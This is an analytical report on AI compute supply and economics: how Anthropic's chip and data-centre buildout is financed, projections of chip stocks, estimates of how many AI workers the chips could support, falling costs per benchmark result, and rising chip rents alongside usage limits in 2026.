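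AI developers earn much less than hyperscalers, so financing is more likely to limit how much compute they can build. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced how outside investors came to lend nearly $50 billion for the plan.

Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion, in three parts, to a company that exists only for this deal. The company uses most of the money to buy over 1 GW of TPU systems, which Anthropic has agreed to lease from it for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt.

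| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. Broadcom then has to cover what A1 and A2 investors are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. B investors are repaid only after A1 and A2 investors. Interest on $24 billion of debt is $660 million a year lower at 5.75% than at 8.5%. Not all of that saving comes from Broadcom's commitment, because A2 investors would also accept less interest in return for being repaid first.

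The buildings have separate financing. Companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity. Fluidstack will rent the data centres and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the investors' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt at one site, Lake Mariner, pays 7.75% interest, so investors evidently see some risk even with Google's support.

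Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' compute. There is good evidence for this in 2026. Investors committed $4.5 billion without a guarantee from Broadcom, relying on Anthropic's ability to pay and the resale value of the chips. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

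It is less clear that this kind of financing can keep growing. Broadcom and its partners want to use it for more than 20 GW of computing systems through 2028. At up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt, 20 GW would cost as much as $690 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion as in the first deal, its guarantees would total about $600 billion. Investors may not trust a guarantee that large, and a collapse in AI demand that bankrupted Broadcom's customers would force it to pay just as its own chip sales fell. Nvidia has taken on a similar risk in Ohio, where it will guarantee about $105 billion of OpenAI's rent and power payments.

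Anthropic signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, according to the title of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. At the August rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together would take almost five years to bring in that much revenue. The deals make sense if revenue keeps growing quickly but could become unaffordable if it doesn't.

### Delays and caps

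Shortages of packaging, memory, transformers and data-centre construction mostly delay the supply of compute, because suppliers know how to expand all of them and today's prices give them good reason to. Fabs cause longer delays, and chipmakers will eventually run out of wafers to divert from other products to AI.

Money could limit the growth of compute, because AI spending can't keep growing 70% a year in an economy that grows by a few per cent unless AI itself changes the economy. Electricity could also limit it if demand kept almost doubling every year. Companies can build more power plants, but they would eventually have to expand the whole electricity system faster than any large country has. Money seems likely to run short first, since lenders can stop lending within weeks.

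Financial analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off. In the consensus forecast published in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, it rises to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then barely changes until 2030. The table combines those figures with price-performance growth of 45% a year, assuming that chips keep the same share of spending and that companies don't retire any chips.

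| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Stock at year end | Growth in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $416 billion | 20 million H100e | about 3× |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 56 million | 2.8× |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 130 million | 2.3× |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 250 million | 1.9× |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 400 million | 1.6× |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 650 million | 1.6× |

Even with this plateau, the stock would grow more than thirtyfold in five years. But growth of 1.6-fold a year would make it much harder for research and deployment to both expand quickly. The forecast could easily be wrong, since analysts have been slow to anticipate the boom. Between January and July 2026, their consensus forecast for that year's capex rose from about $485 billion to $730 billion, according to The Next Web.

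### Whether supply will catch up

The optimistic case rests on manufacturers' response so far. TSMC increased its packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years, and its new 3-nanometre production should arrive in 2027 and 2028. Memory makers have customers willing to pay for their expansion. Fabs and data centres take so long to build that many will open whether or not demand is still growing. If demand has slowed by then, the industry could go suddenly from shortage to surplus, as chip makers often have in the past. The recent fall in chip rents may be an early sign of this shift.

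In the pessimistic case, demand grows faster than supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand at current prices was growing about tenfold a year. It based the demand figure on the number of tokens that Google and other providers process.

At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows by a factor of 2.9 each year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone could have produced about 6 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025 for requests with 25,000 tokens of input. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Demand would have overtaken supply by mid-2026 if the high figure is right, but not until early 2029 if the low one is. The range is wide partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large their models are, and a small model uses much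 less compute per token. Some of the tenfold growth may also come from cheap uses, such as summaries of search results, that would shrink if prices rose.

Compute will probably remain scarce in 2027, because the memory shortage should last all year and the new fab in southern Taiwan won't be producing yet. More supply should arrive from 2028, and scarcity will then depend much more on whether AI revenue has grown enough for investors to keep paying for the buildout.

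## How much work a given stock of chips can do

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million digital workers. Most of the uncertainty in this estimate comes from how many tokens it takes to do an hour of human work.

### From chips to tokens

OpenAI was using about 480,000 H100e to run its models. At full 8-bit speed, those chips could do about 8 × 10^25 FLOP a day:

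> 480,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's figure of about 10^25 FLOP a day is 12% of that peak. This is within the 5% to 30% utilisation range that Epoch assumed, based partly on its estimates for two open models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. That range alone makes the answer uncertain by a factor of six.

OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5. Epoch AI guessed that it has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, so each token would take 100 to 600 billion FLOP. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP a day would be enough for 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

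Usage figures give a second estimate. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier, and Epoch AI projected about 4 billion by September. It assumed 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for companies that use the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API):

> 4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens a day

Combining the two approaches gave a median estimate of about 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI. This is plausible, since Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day.

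The usage estimate falls near the bottom of the range estimated from hardware. GPT-5 may therefore be near the large end of Epoch AI's guess, or OpenAI's chips may have been less busy than Epoch assumed. Reading users' prompts also takes compute, which leaves less for writing answers.

### From tokens to workers

To convert tokens into workers, Epoch AI first used the speed of human thought, which it put at about 380 words a minute. That comes to 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens, over an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

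That calculation assumes that one GPT-5 token is worth as much as one token of human thought. Epoch AI's other method avoids this assumption by using METR's tests, in which people and AI models attempt the same software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI's 19 trillion could do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. At $10 per million output tokens, an hour of work would cost $1 to $10, compared with the $50 to $100 an hour a software engineer might earn.

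Epoch AI combined the two methods to get its median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Some earlier studies compared chips with brains instead. If a human brain does about 10^15 FLOP/s, then 10^25 FLOP a day could run about 100,000 brains around the clock. Counting eight-hour days, as the other methods do, would raise this to about 350,000 workers.

All three methods divide the same daily compute by a different estimate of what one workday requires:

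| Method | Compute per eight-hour workday | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP | 80 million |
| Tokens used on METR's tasks | 4 × 10^17 to 4 × 10^18 FLOP | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Computation in the brain | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP | 350,000 |

The methods disagree because they measure different things. The first counts the words that pass through a person's head. METR's tests count everything a model writes to finish a job, including its plans, false starts and checks. The brain method compares the computing power of brains and chips without measuring the work they produce. A brain also has to see, move and keep a body alive. A language model might need far less computation than a brain to do the same office work, or far more.

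The exchange rate also varies from task to task. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would think, but it may need many more to fix a software bug. METR's tasks are the closest to real work, so the range of 2.4 to 24 million seems the best guide for software. For other work, the range should be wider.

Two rougher calculations support the lower part of that range. caseymilkweed estimates that each hour of expert work takes half an hour on an H100, which would give OpenAI's 480,000 H100e the capacity of about 2.9 million workers. But this isn't independent evidence, because it also uses METR's tasks. In those tests, about 13 hours of human work cost $80 in API use, or roughly $6 an hour, which was half the hourly price of an H100 on Amazon's cloud. The true compute may be lower, because API prices include the developer's margin. A cheaper H100 would make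 the estimate higher, because $6 would then buy more chip time.

The other calculation comes from a personal blog, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*. It assumes that a server with eight chips peaks at 3,000 tokens a second and averages 1,500, and that each AI worker writes 100 tokens a second. One server then supports 15 workers. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could run 900,000 workers at once, or 2.7 million in eight-hour shifts.

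The blog also warns that an AI worker's output depends on the job. It suggests that agents can write reports and code 10 to 100 times as fast as a person working without AI. When they have to click through menus in ordinary desktop software, they take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary and may be slower than a person.

### The work in one training budget

The compute for a training run like Llama 3.1's could instead generate about 45 trillion tokens. At 240,000 tokens per worker-day, that equals about 188 million worker-days, while estimates based on METR's tasks range from 6 to 56 million. With 250 working days in a year, the first estimate equals a year of work by 750,000 people, and the second equals a year of work by 22,000 to 225,000 people.

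These figures probably overstate what Llama 3.1 could do, because the conversion rates come from the performance of GPT-5, a much better model. Llama 3.1 couldn't do many of METR's longer tasks with any number of tokens. The figures also describe a single block of work. If the developer kept running models on the chips, the chips would produce that much again every few months.

### Scaling up to the world's chips

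Suppose all 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 ran models the way OpenAI's 480,000 did. That is about 42 times as many chips, so they would do the work of roughly 290 million people.

The world has about 3.5 billion workers, 12 times as many. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Even at threefold growth, AI would match the human workforce in size early in 2028:

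> 290 million × 3^t = 3.5 billion
>
> t = ln(12) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 2.3 years

That date depends heavily on how many tokens a task takes. Every tenfold change moves it by 2.1 years.

| Tokens per task, relative to the estimate | AI workers at the end of 2025 | Years until 3.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 2.9 billion | 0.2 |
| Same | 290 million | 2.3 |
| 10 times | 29 million | 4.4 |
| 100 times | 2.9 million | 6.5 |

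Slower growth in the supply of chips matters less at first. If hyperscalers' capital spending levels off after 2027, as financial analysts expect, the stock will reach about 250 million H100e at the end of 2028. That would be enough for 3.5 billion workers at the original number of tokens per task, a delay of less than a year compared with threefold growth. But if tasks take ten times as many tokens, the 650 million H100e projected for 2030 would support fewer than a billion workers.

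The illustration leaves no chips for research. If half of them went to training and experiments, the date would be about eight months later. The illustration also assumes that GPT-5 could do everybody's job, which is clearly false.

A year later, Li and Bye (2026) published a new Epoch AI estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, using a different method. They started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component they expect to limit production, and calculated how many GB300 chips manufacturers could build from 2025 to 2027. They then multiplied that total by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

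Those chips could run 33 to 167 million agents at once using the best models. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour job, so together the agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would match the hours of 8 billion employees.

Applying the 2025 method to the roughly 130 million H100e that might exist at the end of 2027 gives about 1.9 billion workers, 3 to 14 times as many as Li and Bye expect from the best models. The gap may be partly because leading models now need more hardware. But Li and Bye count the hours that agents run, and an agent may do several hours of human work in one hour. They also leave out software improvements, since they apply 2026 models to all the chips.

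Their estimate suggests that developers could run out of paying demand before they run out of chips. If only 20% of the compute served paying customers at current API prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. So prices will probably fall, developers may keep more of the chips for research, or some of the chips may be underused.

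### The falling price of a fixed result

The tokens and compute needed for a task also change from year to year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill.

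One of them is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do as well for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives the decline as roughly 725-fold. That is about 90-fold a year, which is far from typical.

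Older estimates vary even more. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond had fallen 40-fold a year. But those estimates used the price per token, which is misleading when newer models write more tokens to answer the same question.

*The Price of Progress* avoids this problem by multiplying each model's prices by the number of tokens it used on the whole test. For its main results, it keeps only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. It then fits a trend in cost over time, adjusting for each model's score. The price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a mathematics test. The central estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold a year, but with only 13 data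 points, the interval is wide enough to include the possibility of no decline.

Costs fell fastest for high scores. On GPQA Diamond, they fell 31-fold a year in the highest group of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Work that AI has only recently become able to do may therefore get cheaper much faster than work it has done for years.

Prices fall much more slowly for a customer who keeps buying the latest model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models into tiers and estimates that the price of a token halves every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Developers keep putting better models into each tier, so customers get much of the progress as better quality rather than lower prices.

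| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token at a fixed score | 9× to 900× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of GPQA Diamond at a fixed score | 5.3× (90% interval 2.4× to 11.5×) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of a mathematics test at a fixed score | 11.7× (5.3× to 25.9×) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of a software test at a fixed score | 4.7× (0.7× to 32×) |
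| Roodman, 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13× |
| Du, 2026 | Price per token, economy models | 1.9× |
| Du, 2026 | Price per token, mid-tier models | 1.6× |

Part of these declines comes from cheaper chips and lower margins, which don't reduce the FLOP needed to do the work. *The Price of Progress* attributes only about a threefold yearly decline to better algorithms, and that figure is more relevant to how much work a fixed stock of chips can do.

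Even a threefold annual gain in efficiency makes a large difference as it compounds. If each year the stock of chips triples and the compute needed per task falls by two-thirds, AI labour grows ninefold a year. In the illustration, AI would then match the human workforce after 14 months instead of 28.

### Harder work takes more tokens

Those gains apply to tasks that stay the same, but people keep giving AI harder ones. A model that reasons at length, uses tools and checks its work generates far more tokens than one that answers immediately. Epoch AI points out that a developer can spread the cost of training over more users, but not the cost of generating these extra tokens.

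*The Price of Progress* found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell sharply, while the cost of running a benchmark on the models of the day stayed flat or rose. The newer models were often larger and reasoned for longer. Customers could have bought the old results for a fraction of the price, but developers and evaluators were more interested in better ones.

Agents have also changed what a token count means. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models, while people used 1.4 trillion. The agents were mostly rereading text, because at each step an agent goes back over its instructions, the files it has opened and the record of its earlier steps.

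On METR's RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents read about 29 million tokens but wrote only about 499,000 in an average eight-hour run, according to figures that caseymilkweed quotes. A run cost about $123, compared with about $1,855 for a human expert.

Rereading takes much less arithmetic than the token count suggests, because a model can reuse intermediate results from text it has already processed, which it stores in a KV cache. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark of coding agents in which more than 95% of lookups find their text in the cache. If the RE-Bench agents had reused 95% of their input, they would have processed only about 1.5 million input tokens afresh. Adding the 499,000 tokens they wrote gives about 2 million, or one-fifteenth of the total.

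But the cache takes up memory, so memory limits on inference matter more for agents. Quilici and colleagues report that long agent sessions now dominate production use of AI models. Hardware has been adapting. Capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by Li's broader index, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power.

Newer models also do the same work with fewer tokens. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of a set of advanced mathematics problems in April 2025. GPT-5.2 solved as many with 5 million in December, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). GPT-5.2 is probably the larger model, so compute use fell by a smaller factor than the token count.

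MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes a similar trade-off. On a test of reasoning over long texts, models trained with about a tenth of the compute needed ten times as many tokens to get the same score. If these models had a third as many parameters, they would still have used about three times as much compute to reach that score. Tokens from weak and strong models represent different amounts of work and take different amounts of compute, so a total token count can hide large differences.

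Using more tokens per task doesn't always make AI labour more expensive. If a one-hour task takes 200,000 tokens and a 40-hour task takes 8 million, the second uses 40 times as many tokens but also replaces 40 times as much human work. A stock of chips can do the work of fewer people only if the compute needed to replace an hour of human work goes up.

When AI moves on to harder work, the hours of work a stock of chips can do may grow much more slowly than algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company's chips can do 1,000 hours of simple work a day. Better algorithms then cut the compute needed for that work by two-thirds, and the company uses the freed chips for harder tasks, which need five times as much compute per hour as the simple work used to. Those chips can do 133 hours of the harder tasks a day, so total AI labour rises by only 13% even though the algorithms are three times as efficient.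 The company may still benefit greatly if the harder work is worth much more.

### When cheaper AI uses more compute

Total demand for compute can rise even when each task needs less of it, because lower prices lead people to use AI more. Economists call this increase in use the rebound effect. When the extra use exceeds the compute saved, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who made the argument about coal in 1865.

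The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. With an elasticity of 1, a 1% cut in price increases use by about 1%. Suppose algorithms become g times as efficient, the price of a task falls in proportion, and the elasticity is ε:

> number of tasks grows by g^ε
>
> total compute grows by g^ε ÷ g = g^(ε − 1)

For a tenfold gain in efficiency:

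| Elasticity | Tasks done | Total compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× |
| 1 | 10× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 32× | 3.2× |

Total compute grows if the elasticity is above 1. The threshold is lower when prices fall faster than compute per task, which happens when chips get cheaper or margins shrink. If the price falls fivefold and compute per task falls threefold, total compute rises if use more than triples, which requires an elasticity above about 0.68.

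The rebound works differently during a shortage, because companies can't add chips at will. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and algorithms become three times as efficient. The chips do three times as much work whatever the elasticity of demand, as long as customers want the extra work at some price. With an elasticity of 1.5, the price of a task roughly halves, and each chip brings in 44% more revenue than before. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls to a ninth, and each chip brings in two-thirds less. So when demand is elastic, better algorithms make chips more valuable and the shortage feels worse, even though AI does three times as much work.

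It is hard to know which case applies, because models get better while they get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, but this is demand at current prices, so the growth mainly reflects better models and wider adoption rather than elasticity. 01.me expects companies to put efficiency gains into more capable agents in 2026 and 2027, so that customers save little, and the flat cost of running benchmarks is consistent with that. Elasticity also differs between uses. A company that already summarises every document it receives would use few extra tokens if summaries got cheaper, but one that could now afford to have AI check its software every hour might use a hundred times as many.

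### When ability runs out before compute

A worker count doesn't measure which jobs the AI can do, and in 2025 AI could not do most jobs. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed, measures this with real freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects from 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, that took professionals more than 6,000 hours, an average of more than 25 hours each. The Decoder puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each.

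An agent has to do each project from beginning to end. Human evaluators compare its work with a professional's and decide whether it is at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025, the best agent completed about 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5%. More chips would have made almost no difference to the rest. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, about twice Opus 4.8's score, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Part of the improvement may have come from better software around the models, since the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* mentions stronger tools for the new agents. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

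Reliability also affects the amount of compute needed for useful work, because failed attempts use compute too. An agent that tries every project makes an average of 40 attempts for each one that passes if its success rate is 2.5%, but only 2.4 if the rate is 41.3%. If every attempt uses the same amount of compute, that improvement cuts the compute per accepted project by 94%. Customers can avoid some of the waste by learning which projects an agent is likely to fail, but somebody still has to check the work.

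A rough calculation shows how quickly compute can replace AI's ability as the limit on deployment. If the index represented all the work of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers, AI could have done the work of 25 million of them in October 2025 and 413 million in November 2026. In the illustration, the chips available at the end of 2025 could do the work of 290 million workers, or about 130 million if 44% of chips run models, as at OpenAI. With the same share running models, the roughly 55 million H100e at the end of 2026 could do the work of about 350 million. In little more than a year, compute went from five times what AI could use to slightly less.

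The comparison keeps compute per task at its 2025 level. If better algorithms cut that compute by two-thirds over the year, the chips would support about a billion workers, and ability would still be the tighter limit. If the newly possible projects need ten times as much compute per hour as METR's software tasks, compute would be by far the tighter limit.

The index probably also overstates how much of a job AI can take over. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole digital job. An employee also has to work out what a client wants, remember what happened last month and coordinate with colleagues. On the other hand, software development, which agents do best, makes up only part of the index. Compute can run short there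 even while models still can't do the work of designers and architects.

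## What chip rents and usage limits reveal

Companies can rent AI chips by the hour, and a shortage should push the rent up. By late November 2026, renting an H100 cost nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), even though Nvidia introduced the chip in 2022 and now sells newer ones that offer far more computation per dollar.

If anyone could buy one of those newer chips and have it running the next day, their cost would cap the H100's rent. A B200 has about 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, so few customers would pay more for an H100 than 40% of what it costs to own and run a B200. But when new chips are sold out and data centres are full, customers who need computing power this month can't buy and install a B200 in time, so the H100's rent depends on what its work is worth to the customers competing for it. That value can grow as the chip ages,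 because an H100 can run a better model now than it could a year ago.

### What an hour on a chip costs its owner

To judge how much of a rent is due to scarcity, we need to know what the owner would have to charge without any. A simple estimate is:

> hourly cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate) ÷ 8,760 hours + power + overhead

Interest is the return on the money tied up in the chip, and depreciation is the share of its value that the chip loses each year. For a $26,000 H100 with 10% interest and 20% depreciation, the chip alone costs:

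> $26,000 × (0.10 + 0.20) ÷ 8,760 ≈ $0.89 an hour

The market rent was about $2.88 in October 2026, more than three times as much. But roughly half of the gap pays for other things the owner has to provide.

| Cost | Assumption | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 10% interest, 20% depreciation | $0.89 |
| Rest of the server | 38% of the chip's price, same rates | $0.34 |
| Building | $10.6 billion per gigawatt, 10% interest, 5% depreciation | $0.25 |
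| Electricity | 1.4 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.11 |
| Total, if always rented | | $1.59 |
| Total, if rented 80% of the time | | $1.96 |

The building cost comes from the loans for Anthropic's five data-centre sites. The 1.4 kilowatts is twice what the chip draws, to allow for servers and cooling. The 80% comes from *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) by Ornn Data, which publishes an index of chip rents. It is the average occupancy of A100s, the generation before the H100, between March and September 2026.

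About 90 cents remains. Part of it pays for staff, repairs, software, sales and taxes, and part compensates the owner for the risk that the customer leaves at the end of the hour or that rents collapse. The rest is scarcity rent, which may be small. If the owner expects the equipment to lose 30% of its value each year instead of 20%, the total rises to about $2.48 and only 40 cents remains.

A year earlier, an H100 would have rented for about $1.80, if the 60% increase applies to the same price series. That is slightly below the estimated cost, so whatever scarcity rent H100s now earn seems to have appeared during 2026.

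Newer chips earn much more. On the same assumptions, a $37,000 B200 that draws 1,000 watts costs about $2.80 an hour to provide. By late November it rented for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The lowest published rent estimate, $6.62, is still more than twice the cost. At current rents, a B200 earns back its purchase price in about nine months, according to an Ornn estimate cited in Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article.

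Customers may also be paying partly for memory. The H200 is no faster at arithmetic than the H100 but has more and faster memory. It rented for $6.88 in the same week that the H100 rented for $2.95.

### Where the figures come from

Several firms publish indexes of chip rents, and the indexes differ in both level and trend. The table gives their figures for a B200 in early December.

| Index | Coverage | Rent per hour | Three months earlier |
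|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn | Completed rentals | $8.92 | $6.38 |
| S&P Platts | United States, launched in late November | $8.24 | none |
| SemiAnalysis | A chip research firm's spot prices | $6.62 | $5.52 |

The rent rose 40% in three months by Ornn's figures and 20% by SemiAnalysis's. A fourth firm, Silicon Data, publishes daily indexes for six AI chips. For the H100 and A100, its indexes cover both hyperscalers and neoclouds, which are companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI chips. Most of the data behind all the firms' indexes comes from neoclouds, as Сизов notes, while hyperscalers do more of their business through long contracts. The indexes are therefore a poor guide to what the largest customers pay.

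Investors' charts of rising rents and falling token prices use data from the same few firms. The chart in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) uses data from Silicon Data and Ramp, a company that manages business spending. A similar chart, described in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), uses Ornn's data for both lines. Even when several charts agree, they may be showing the same thinly traded part of the market.

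Rent data from a single week are especially unreliable. Ornn's H200 rent on 23 November was 16% below its 11 November peak, but the H200 rent that EconoTimes tracks rose 14.7% in the week to 28 November.

### Limits instead of higher prices

AI companies responded to the shortage partly by limiting use. In late March 2026, some heavy users of Claude used up their five-hour allowances in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American. Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their allowances faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools, including OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as its coding assistant reached four million weekly developers.

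Usage limits on subscriptions are weaker evidence of scarcity than they look. A subscriber who pays $20 a month pays nothing extra for each additional request, so some people will use far more than $20 worth of computing. Heavier use costs the provider more, as Lennart Heim points out, so a flat-rate plan needs some limit whether or not chips are scarce.

Still, Anthropic tightened its limits within weeks, and for peak hours in particular, which suggests that it was short of chips and that part of the problem was timing. Customers use AI mostly when they are awake, while training runs day and night, so a company can turn users away at noon and have capacity for them at 3 a.m.

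Developers can also save compute in ways that customers may not notice. ChatGPT's automatic mode sends easy questions to models that answer immediately, and Anthropic made the smaller Claude Sonnet a default. Restricted releases are harder to interpret because a developer may hold back a model for safety reasons as well as lack of chips.

Staff at the leading companies described a severe shortage. OpenAI's finance chief spoke of shelved projects. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio product, guessed in February that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a "single digit %" every day, according to PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead*. Even 1% a day would multiply the gap by 38 in a year, so his guess can't have held for long. He also expected compute to limit AI's effect on the economy. In a leaked slide from 2025,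 Google told staff that its AI compute had to double every six months. That is fourfold growth a year, compared with about 2.6-fold for the world's total.

What companies paid is better evidence than what their staff said. Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent Colossus 1, a whole data centre. SpaceX could spare it because the company had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites, so even in a shortage, it had many chips that it couldn't use well.

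The market for old chips provides some of the clearest evidence. Between March and September 2026, the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%, according to Ornn's paper. The number listed grew by 13% over the same period, so customers were renting about 37% more A100s:

> 1.13 × 0.90 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.37

They were also paying 20% more for each one. Since both the price and the quantity rose, demand must have grown. If the rent had risen because owners were withdrawing chips, customers would have ended up with fewer of them.

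A100s remain useful partly because some models suit them. Ornn calculated that, at full utilisation, a rented A100 could run gpt-oss-120b, an open model with 5.1 billion active parameters, for $0.12 per million output tokens, compared with $0.27 on a rented H100. The tests used different software setups, so the exact ratio is doubtful. Ornn doesn't claim to have shown that open models caused the rise in A100 rents.

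### Rents rose while token prices fell

Token prices fell sharply in 2026 while chip rents rose. If a chip shortage is keeping AI from customers, it should eventually raise token prices too, as Epoch AI had expected for the largest models.

From late August to late November, Ornn's B200 rent index rose 48%. Over the same three months, its figure for Anthropic's token price fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million tokens. For revenue per chip to keep up with the rent, each chip would have had to produce almost three times as many tokens:

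> 1.48 ÷ (0.75 ÷ 1.46) ≈ 2.9

If the cost of a fixed result falls by 47% a quarter, as Roodman estimates, that would account for a factor of about 1.9. The rest must come from lower margins or a change in what customers buy, such as more use of smaller models or cached text. Phillips attributes the fall in prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

He concludes that the AI industry charges less than its costs and that the gap is growing. That probably overstates the problem for Anthropic, which took in more than $5 for each dollar of compute it used to serve customers in the first half of 2026. Large developers also rent many of their chips under contracts signed before the latest rent increases. The problem is more serious for a small company that rents chips at current prices and sells tokens from an open model.

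A company that is turning customers away has little reason to cut prices. The price cuts therefore suggest that by autumn, the leading developers had the capacity to serve more customers who pay by the token. They may still have been short of chips for research, and that demand could have kept chip rents high even as token prices fell.

Business spending supports the same conclusion. Ramp has data on what tens of thousands of American companies pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Their spending on tokens jumped 42% in July, then grew only 1.5% over August and September combined and 1.65% in October. Because total spending still rose slightly, usage was growing just enough to make up for lower prices, although Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said that the Jevons paradox had stopped working because usage no longer grew enough to do so.

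Glyman thinks much of the work companies give to AI doesn't need a smarter model, so once a model is good enough, a lower price creates little new demand. The largest customers slowed their spending first. If he is right, adoption limited AI work at these companies more than compute did. But the slowdown may have been brief. In the week to 15 November, spending was 12% higher than a month earlier, with usage up 27% and the average price down 11%.

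### Rents fall in late November

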